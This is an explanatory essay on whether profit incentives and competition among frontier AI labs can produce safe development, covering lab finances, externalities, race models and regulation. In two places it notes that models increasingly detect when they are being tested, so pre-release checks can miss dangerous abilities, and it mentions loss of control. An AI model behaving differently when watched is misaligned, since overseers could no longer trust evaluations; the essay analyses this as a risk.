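# Whether capitalist incentives can be reconciled with safe frontier AI development, and what a post-scarcity economy would change

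## The two questions and the economics they rest on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, called labs, develop these systems with money from private investors who expect a return, and the labs compete to be first. A careless lab could harm people well beyond its shareholders and customers. So people who study AI, and some who build it, ask whether commercial incentives can produce safe development, on their own or under rules.

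The other question, what a post-scarcity economy would change, comes from the labs' own forecasts. Some of their leaders expect machine intelligence and cheap energy to make goods so plentiful that capital no longer works as it does now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the task of managing abundance "a real change to how capitalism has worked" (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, 2026).

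Investors are funding a technology that, if these forecasts hold, could eliminate the kind of return they hope to earn. If abundance removed the need to earn a profit, it might also remove a reason to cut corners on safety, but labs would first have to build the powerful systems under today's incentives.

### How a lab earns its money

To train a model, a lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026.

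That figure leaves out most of the work needed to decide which run to do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power ("compute") for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. The estimate covers one company in one year, so the ratio may not hold for other companies or years.

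All of it is a fixed cost, which the lab bears whether one person uses the model or a billion do. The marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is tiny by comparison. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, explained in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent in July 2026, to $1.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word). At that price, an answer of 1,000 tokens sells for about an eighth of a cent, which indicates the order of magnitude of the marginal cost but not its exact value.

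A lab has to repay the fixed cost from its revenue. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, on compute and infrastructure (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). That bill covers answering customers as well as training models. At an eighth of a cent each, trillions of answers would cost billions of dollars. In this respect a lab is more like an electricity company than a seller of packaged software, because its costs rise with how much customers use.

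A lab's profit on a model is (*p* − *c*)*q* − *F*, where *p* is the price of an answer, *c* its marginal cost, *q* the number of answers sold and *F* the fixed cost. The lab breaks even when *q* reaches *F*/(*p* − *c*). Suppose *F* is $5 billion and each answer brings in a tenth of a cent more than it costs. The lab then has to sell five trillion answers. With a billion customers each asking ten questions a day, that takes 500 days, and a rival may well have a better model out by then. If the rival's prices also halve the margin, it takes 1,000 days. When several labs sell equally good answers, competition drives the price towards *c* and none of them recovers *F*. Customers will pay extra for the best model, so labs are under pressure to stay ahead.

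The numbers in that example are illustrative, but labs do face this pressure. According to Nolan, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Labs also have to pay for chips and buildings years before the customers arrive. Friar names product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships as OpenAI's sources of funds. When Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The company has promised to spend far more than that, about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is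 around thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the plan only works if revenue keeps growing fast.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute produces better AI. The loop presumably also runs in reverse, so a lab that falls behind would lose customers whose money would have helped it catch up.

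Investors' claims have limits at some labs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors largely decide how much weight to give each side.

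### What "safety" covers, and who bears the harm

"Safety" covers harms that have very little in common economically. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. For analysing incentives, it is more useful to sort them by who is harmed and whether that person can impose consequences on the lab.

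Markets can correct ordinary product errors because the customer who pays for the product also suffers the harm. If a model invents a legal citation, the lawyer who relied on it notices, and the firm takes its business to another lab. But customers can only punish failures they can see, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so pre-release checks can miss a dangerous ability.

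Now suppose that a fraudster pays for the model and uses it to write convincing scam messages. The victim has no part in the sale, and the subscription price doesn't cover the victim's losses. Economists call these losses an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Bengio and colleagues find that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, though nobody has good data on how often. Externalities can also be benefits, such as when a rival learns from a frontier lab which methods work without paying for that knowledge. Epoch AI points out that the rival can then repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

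Job losses fit this scheme less well. A translator who loses work to a model is worse off, but the harm comes through a lower price for translation, which benefits buyers. Economists usually treat this as a distributional problem, separate from externalities like those from scams.

The most severe potential harms are catastrophic. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or AI systems might come to act outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues call the second case loss of control and classify it as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is uncertain, but the damage would reach everyone, including the lab's own staff and shareholders, so a lab has some selfish reason to avoid it.

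That selfish reason can be small compared with the whole harm. Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that one person's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded for not paying. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $1 billion and spares the world $100 billion of expected damage, of which the lab's owners would have borne a thousandth. The precaution is worth $100 million to them. A lab that served only its owners' interests would decline it, even though the expected benefit to the world is a hundred times the cost. Each lab would also prefer that its rivals pay for the protection, since it benefits from their caution for free. "Safety spending" below means whatever a lab gives up to lower the chance of harm, including money, compute and time.

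### Scarcity, abundance and rent

The question about abundance depends on what "scarcity" means. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour as a relationship between "ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". A good can be scarce in this sense without being in short supply. A loaf in a full bakery is scarce because people would take more bread if it were free, and because the flour, the oven and the baker's time could have been used for something else. Robbins also counted time among the scarce means, so on a strict reading scarcity would persist however cheap production became, because people would still have to choose how to spend their time.

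Abundance is a weaker condition. The cost of a good must fall a lot, but its price need not reach zero. Friar uses the word in roughly this way, for intelligence that becomes more capable and more affordable, and OpenAI still charges for it. Friar also argues that cheaper intelligence makes more work worth doing. If so, total spending can rise while the price of answers falls, and the chips that produce them can stay scarce. The labs' spending on chips fits this pattern. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

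In a post-scarcity economy, most of the goods people want would be so cheap that their prices would no longer shape how people live. This is a matter of degree. Tap water in a rich city comes close, because households pay for it but hardly any plan their spending around the bill.

Some assets tend not to get cheaper in this way because nobody can readily make more of them. Their owners can charge more than it takes to keep them in use, and economists call the extra income a scarcity rent. City-center land is the textbook example. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, describes rents more generally as profits above the competitive level that come from control over a scarce resource.

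Rijo reported that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Part of the premium pays for flexibility. The rest is probably scarcity rent, which goes to whoever had chips free when Anthropic needed them. The premium should shrink if builders can add data centres quickly enough.

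### What people mean by "capital"

Much of the confusion about AI and the end of capitalism comes from the word "capital", which people use in three ways. It can mean physical assets, such as chips and power plants. It can also mean the act of building those assets, which economists call capital formation. This requires somebody to save, which means putting resources into a factory instead of consumption. Finally, it can mean the income of the owners, as in the complaint that capital takes too much of what the economy produces.

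A single data centre involves all of these. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the initial outlay equals about 42 years of running costs. Few labs would want to pay that much themselves. Dina describes a deal from October 2026 in which several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will cover losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. The chips are physical capital, and the decision to put money into them is capital formation. The lease payments are the income from owning the chips, and they go to the financiers rather than to Anthropic.

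A forecast about capital should specify whether it concerns the need for machines, the need for people to save, or the income of capital's owners, because these can change independently. Hardly anyone thinks that a rich, automated economy would do without machines. It is less obvious that it would still need people to save, because if machines could build other machines from cheap energy, people would give up less consumption for each new power plant. The owners' income would fall if machines became so common that each brought in little income, and it would rise if machines took over work that now earns people a wage while some necessary input stayed scarce.

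### The main positions

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is among the most optimistic that commercial incentives can produce safety. She holds that customers want safe and reliable AI and will reward the labs that sell it. By contrast, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model of a race between developers to argue that rivalry can push them to skimp on precautions. O'Reilly sees the danger in the gap between what is profitable for a company and what is good for society, and would narrow that gap with disclosure and open standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants labs to coordinate on how fast they advance, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes the same call.

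The disagreement about abundance is older than AI. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that capital could become so plentiful that its owners would lose the income they draw from its scarcity. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued almost the opposite in 2025, that once machines can replace workers almost completely, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners.

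## The case that safe AI is good business

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2024 that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money", according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a profile in TIME. Daniela Amodei expressed the same view in a December 2025 WIRED article headlined "Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI". If they are right, a lab that wants to make money will spend on safety without anyone forcing it to.

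Most of the people who make this case sell AI or invest in companies that do. They may be right, and they know their customers better than outsiders do, but customers' purchases are better evidence of what they value than sellers' claims.

### What customers pay for

Businesses lose money when a model invents facts or leaks secrets, so they should pay more for one that does so less often. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's operation in the Americas, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. Dario Amodei told Kahn that selling to businesses also gives a lab better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to rely on advertising and so profit from addictive products.

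Demand for safe AI should be strongest among banks and hospitals, which have their own regulators. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view. Johnston's account is probably the best evidence for the market view, since buyers asked for safety unprompted, but it comes from one executive, and his company is an investor in Anthropic.

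A reputation for caution can also weaken a lab's political support. Kahn reports that officials in the Trump administration were sceptical of or openly hostile to Anthropic's positions on safety. One of them, David Sacks, accused the company of exaggerating dangers to get rules that would benefit it.

Market share is harder to interpret. Menlo Ventures, another investor in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that the company had about a third of the business market in 2025, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes the numbers, and Kahn attributes them mainly to Claude's better performance at tasks businesses care about, especially writing code. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for a product that generates working apps and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. None of the buyers Kahn describes clearly gave up performance to get safety,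 which is the choice that would test the claim.

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey from the first half of 2026 of 820 people who make decisions about AI for their organisations. The leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). This doesn't show that safety is unimportant to buyers, since they could choose those answers and still refuse a model that leaks data. It also doesn't show what they would pay for safety.

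Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. If that is right, it suggests that many customers put capability first. Mowshowitz also thinks the company's share filing downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be odd if investors paid extra for that willingness. But lawyers write such filings cautiously, so their tone is only weak evidence.

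### Safety work that improves the product

Some methods that help keep powerful AI safe also raise a company's profit within a year or so. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, call such a method an "alignment windfall". An "alignment tax" is a loss of performance, money or time that a lab accepts for the sake of safety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that also has commercial benefits. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse some dangerous requests. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is much of what makes a chatbot worth paying for.

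Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might also serve both safety and business. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's researchers found millions of "features" inside a version of Claude, each a combination of artificial neurons that represents a concept, and changed the model's behaviour by switching features on and off. Such a tool could help expose a model that hides dangerous abilities, and could also help engineers find out why a customer's application keeps failing. Product design can serve both purposes too. A company that sells literature reviews to scientists might have its AI work in small steps that a person can check. Its customers will pay for this because they have reputations to protect, and the small steps also keep the system easy to supervise.

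Labs have every reason to adopt a safety measure that also makes them money, so researchers who discover one can change what labs do without persuading anybody to make a sacrifice. However, nobody seems to have measured how much of the safety work that matters is profitable. Some of it probably can't be, since a lab that holds back a finished model for six months of extra tests loses six months of sales.

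Another worry is that profitable safety methods make each use of AI safer while increasing its use. Unreliable models are hard to sell for important work, which slows their spread. A method that fixes the visible errors removes this obstacle but may leave the rarer, more serious failures unfixed.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that a lab can show that a responsible practice is possible and then use "market-like forces" to get its rivals to adopt it. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from building safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind.

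Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it.

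The mechanism is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and a lab that loses several of them over one policy will notice. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. A list of practices with the dates each lab adopted them would be a much better test.

The best-documented candidate for X is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company has strong enough safeguards. Perrigo notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. That order of events fits Amodei's story, but it would also fit if the labs had arrived at similar policies because they faced the same critics and governments. Copying a policy is also easier than accepting the delay it might one day require. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall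 by the wayside to the profit motive".

In a newer case, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. By November it had started working with them, and Amodei points out that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals do the same, government influence may be as much the reason as market incentives.

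Amodei admits that a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' safety standards, but that its lead also speeds up the field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei doesn't claim that markets will produce safe AI without rules. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and his November essay proposes legislation.

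Revenue from customers can also pay for safety research, including the systems it studies. Amodei told Perrigo that the dangers of AI are "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. One per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $100 million, so even a small share of a lab's budget buys a lot of research. Amodei writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but this is hard to check. The same revenue also pays for the next, more capable model, so whether commercial success makes AI safer on balance depends on how fast safety research advances compared with AI capabilities.

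### Selling safety itself

Other people want safety to be the product. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston proposes to "make safety profitable" by investing in companies that build safeguards. He founded the Safe AI Fund, which makes such investments, so he stands to gain if other investors agree. The fund has invested in Lucid Computing, which uses cryptography to verify where an AI computation takes place, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against digital attacks. Ralston's model is the cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion and credits with making online business possible.

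Founders who favour this route also argue that paying customers quickly show a company whether its tool is useful, while a team living on grants can spend years on a problem nobody has. They add that venture capital is a far larger pool of money than philanthropy, and that a government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy. This last point is perhaps the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on market demand for the safeguard.

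The comparison with cybersecurity also points to a limit to the business case for safety, since a company buys a firewall to protect itself but has much less reason to buy a tool that protects strangers from its own AI. Ralston concedes that the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment and international cooperation.

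### Which harms the market handles

These mechanisms give a lab reason to prevent harm to its customers, but they miss harm to outsiders. Suppose a safety measure costs a lab 10 and prevents expected harm of 8 to its customers and 30 to outsiders. The customers will pay at most 8 extra for the safer product. The lab would lose at least 2, so it declines, even though society would have gained 8 + 30 − 10 = 28.

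If the customers' share were 12, the lab could charge up to 12 more, earn as much as 2 on the measure, and go ahead. The outsiders' share is 30 in both cases and doesn't affect the decision. When the lab does act, outsiders benefit only because the measure also protects someone who pays.

The other mechanisms can be added to the same calculation. If the measure also adds 3 to the product's value, the lab can recover 11 and will pay for the measure even when the customers' share of the harm is only 8. A good reputation that saves 3 in recruiting would have the same effect.

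In these terms, wrong answers and leaked company data fall mostly in the customers' column, and scams and non-consensual images in the outsiders'. Harm to outsiders can also damage a customer's reputation, which moves a little of the outsiders' 30 into the customers' column. A bank, for example, doesn't want news reports that its chatbot helped a terrorist. Kahn lists instructions for making a bioweapon among the outputs that business customers want a model to refuse, along with leaked secrets and hate speech.

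Customers bear only a tiny share of the harm from the largest catastrophes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Every customer would prefer to avoid such a catastrophe, but each has the same reason as a lab to let someone else pay for prevention.

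### A model of sellers and their supplier

Many people use frontier AI through another company's product, which makes it less clear who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

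The chatbot's provider and the travel agencies can both make it safer by paying for more training data. The provider first chooses how much to buy, each agency negotiates a fee for access, the agencies add training of their own, and then they compete for travellers. Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards, so that everyone anticipates the later steps when making a decision.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*e*ᵝ, where *e* is the total safety training behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly accidents decline with training. The agency adds training until the next piece of data costs more than it saves. Its target for *e* is therefore (β*bA*/λ) raised to the power 1/(1 + β), where λ is the price of data and *A* is the profit an agency loses when its own cost per sale rises. If the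 provider has already supplied part of the target, the agency supplies only the rest.

Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest in safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. For the agencies as a group, much of that gain cancels out. In Tsoy's formulas, *A* is (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise industry profit, where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five agencies, γ at one half and β at 1, the factor is about 2.3, and each chatbot gets roughly 53% more safety training than would be best for industry profit. Fiercer competition doesn't necessarily raise the target for *e*, though. As the number of agencies grows, each one sells and earns less, so both *A* and the target fall.

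The extra 53% is "too much" only from the industry's point of view. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also counts what consumers gain from their purchases, but not the harm accidents do to them. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of investment can go up or down, because safer chatbots cause fewer accidents per sale but also lower costs and increase sales, which creates more chances for accidents.

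The provider has a weaker motive to do safety work. That work helps every agency, but the provider is paid for it only through access fees, and bargaining leaves it with a fraction of the value it creates. Suppose it gets half under a flat subscription, the agencies still do some training themselves, and the effect of the provider's training grows with the square root of the data it buys. The provider will then buy about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. Per-token fees, which OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Luna, weaken the motive further. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't.

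This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. Suppose five agencies each aim for a safety level of 100 and the provider's training contributes 40, so each agency adds 60. If the provider contributed 70, each agency would add only 30 and the total would still be 100. The industry would save money because the provider would do the extra work once, instead of five agencies each doing it separately.

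The same arithmetic determines what regulation achieves:

- **A minimum standard for the finished chatbot** changes nothing if it is below 100. A higher standard makes the chatbots safer, and the provider invests at least as much as before.
- **An audit that sets a minimum for the provider's model** mostly shifts work from the agencies to the provider until the required contribution passes 100. Only then do the chatbots become safer.
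- **Larger fines for accidents** raise *b* and with it the agencies' target, at the expense of profits.
- **Subsidies for safety training** can raise both safety and profits, but the government has to find the money.

If either minimum is too strict, agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Merely moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees.

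Tsoy's results support the market view for accidents that cost the agencies money. In the earlier example, these correspond to the customers' 8 and whatever part of the outsiders' 30 comes back as fines. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the model has no prize for reaching the frontier first. Tsoy argues that adding providers would mainly lower their fees, provided that customers face switching costs. Without those costs, price competition would leave the providers with no profit from serving customers.

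### Whether buyers can tell

All of this assumes that buyers know what they are getting. A customer can test a model's writing in an afternoon but can't easily tell whether it would help a fraudster or fail once in a million uses. In the earlier case where the measure is worth 12 to customers, if they doubt the lab and value its promise at only half, they will pay 6, and the lab won't spend 10. Labs that skip the measure can make the same promise for free. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one.

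The usual solution is an independent audit. If the audit costs 1 and buyers believe the result, the lab can charge up to 12 for a safety measure that now costs 11 including the audit, so safety is profitable again. Amodei proposes inspectors who would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Access to the training process should help with a problem Bengio and colleagues raised, that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

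An auditor that depends on the lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Tsoy's model leaves out this problem by assuming perfect enforcement. Even an accurate certificate only helps the lab collect the customers' share. In the original example that share was 8, too little to make the measure profitable however much information customers had. The outsiders who stood to lose 30 could also read the certificate, but they have no purchase to withhold, so they would need a regulator or a court to act on it.

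## The case that competition defeats safety

Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers includes no prize for reaching the frontier first. Real labs believe there is one, and this belief changes how each lab handles risks that fall on everybody.

Suppose three labs would each lose something worth 100 in a catastrophe. If one lab speeds up, the probability of catastrophe rises by 3 percentage points, and its own chance of winning a prize worth 40 rises by 10 points. Its expected gain is 4 (10% of 40) and its expected loss is 3 (3% of 100), so it speeds up. The other two face the same choice and do the same. Each lab's chance of winning is then back where it started, but the probability of catastrophe has risen by 9 points, so each has an expected loss of 9.

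A lab that held back while the others sped up would do slightly worse still. It would lose 6 to the added risk and another 4 because its rivals' speed had cut its chance of winning the prize by 10 percentage points. All three labs would therefore welcome a rule that kept everyone slow, and each would be tempted to break it.

Two forces produce this result. One is the contest, in which the 4 that a lab gains by speeding up comes entirely from its rivals. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on others. When a lab speeds up, the three labs lose 9 in total, but that lab counts only its own loss of 3. Removing either force would stop the race here. Without the contest, the lab would compare a gain of 0 with a loss of 3. If the contest remained but the lab had to bear its rivals' losses as well as its own, it would compare a gain of 4 with a loss of 9. These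 figures leave out everyone outside the labs, who would bear most of the harm.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the first well-known mathematical version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

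A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected value by ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by ε/*n*. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

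When μ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still have a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A larger μ also makes disaster less likely, because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins.

The risk of disaster is usually higher when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts its safety just far enough to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% without this information and 67% with it.

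### Whether more labs make the race worse

Adding teams usually raises the danger in this model. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

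In the model, a firm also expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so staying in at least gives it a chance of winning.

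Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the same cutoff. When there are few firms, extra resources improve safety because each firm can devote some to safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three labs.

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects safety. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, modelled players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more reduces the recklessness. All players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can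 last. Both models find that having any rival is dangerous, but a merger that took the industry from five labs to four would reduce the danger in the other model and might increase it in this one.

### When rivals can hold each other back

In these models, each lab chooses how to balance speed and safety only once. Real labs watch each other and adjust, which gives them a chance to cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government telling them to.

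Each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (an all-out race) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* below one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm goes above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

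If two evenly matched firms both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below this gain, pacing cannot last. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to the speed of safety would reduce its profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − *g*)α, because it would also fall behind. Racing ends on its own only if the hazard exceeds this higher value. Between the two values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

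In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the two values at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. From a level start, both firms would rather pace together, which is worth 0.40 to each per unit of its initial profit, than race together, which is worth 0.34. Yet a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. To stop racing, each firm has to believe that the other will pace too. They can support that belief by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away.

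Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, firms are more patient, or the hazard is higher. When the hazard is low, racing is the only outcome. "Low" here means low compared with the firms' profits, which are all they lose in a disaster, so a risk they find worth taking could still be far too high for everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it. With *g* at one half, a firm could race for those six months and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rivals noticed. At moderate levels of hazard, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, as Anthropic has done, would shorten the delay.

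That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information was dangerous. The results probably differ because teams in their model move only once, so the leader learns from information how much safety it must give up, but nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for labs that release several models a year.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its compute among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes models stronger. Safety research gets 5%. Each lab chooses a share *x* for capability research and keeps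 it for the whole period.

Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months running dangerous systems, so delay isn't automatically safer. A lab must also cut research sharply to gain much time, because its compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% stretches the takeoff from 18 months to only about 22.

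Gan combines these effects in the "value of a month", *V* = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*). *H* is the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff, and the probability of getting through safely is e to the power −*H*. *H*′(*x*) is the extra hazard from a small rise in the research share, and τ(*x*) is the number of months the rise saves. *V* is therefore the hazard that labs would avoid with each month of delay. At a research share of 50%, *V* is 8.3% a month, so one more month would lower *H* by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

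Labs keep slowing down as long as *V* is above a hurdle, which is the cost to them of another month. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every lab at once, the hurdle is just the discount rate *r*, 0.25% a month. One of the labs gets the prize in any case, so all they lose by waiting is time. When *N* labs race, the hurdle becomes *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π:

- **The hazard externality** turns *r* into *Nr*, because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three labs this part of the hurdle is 0.75%.
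- **The contest** adds κ(*N* − 1)π. The prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to earn, here one half. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075, so that a lead of one year multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5. This part comes to 7.5%.

Together they make 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table gives the consequences, including some for other numbers of labs.

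| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

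The 69 months would be best for the labs jointly. But they require labs to almost stop capability research, and few governments would find it easy to impose that for years. The rule allowing a one-year delay is probably a more realistic comparison, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

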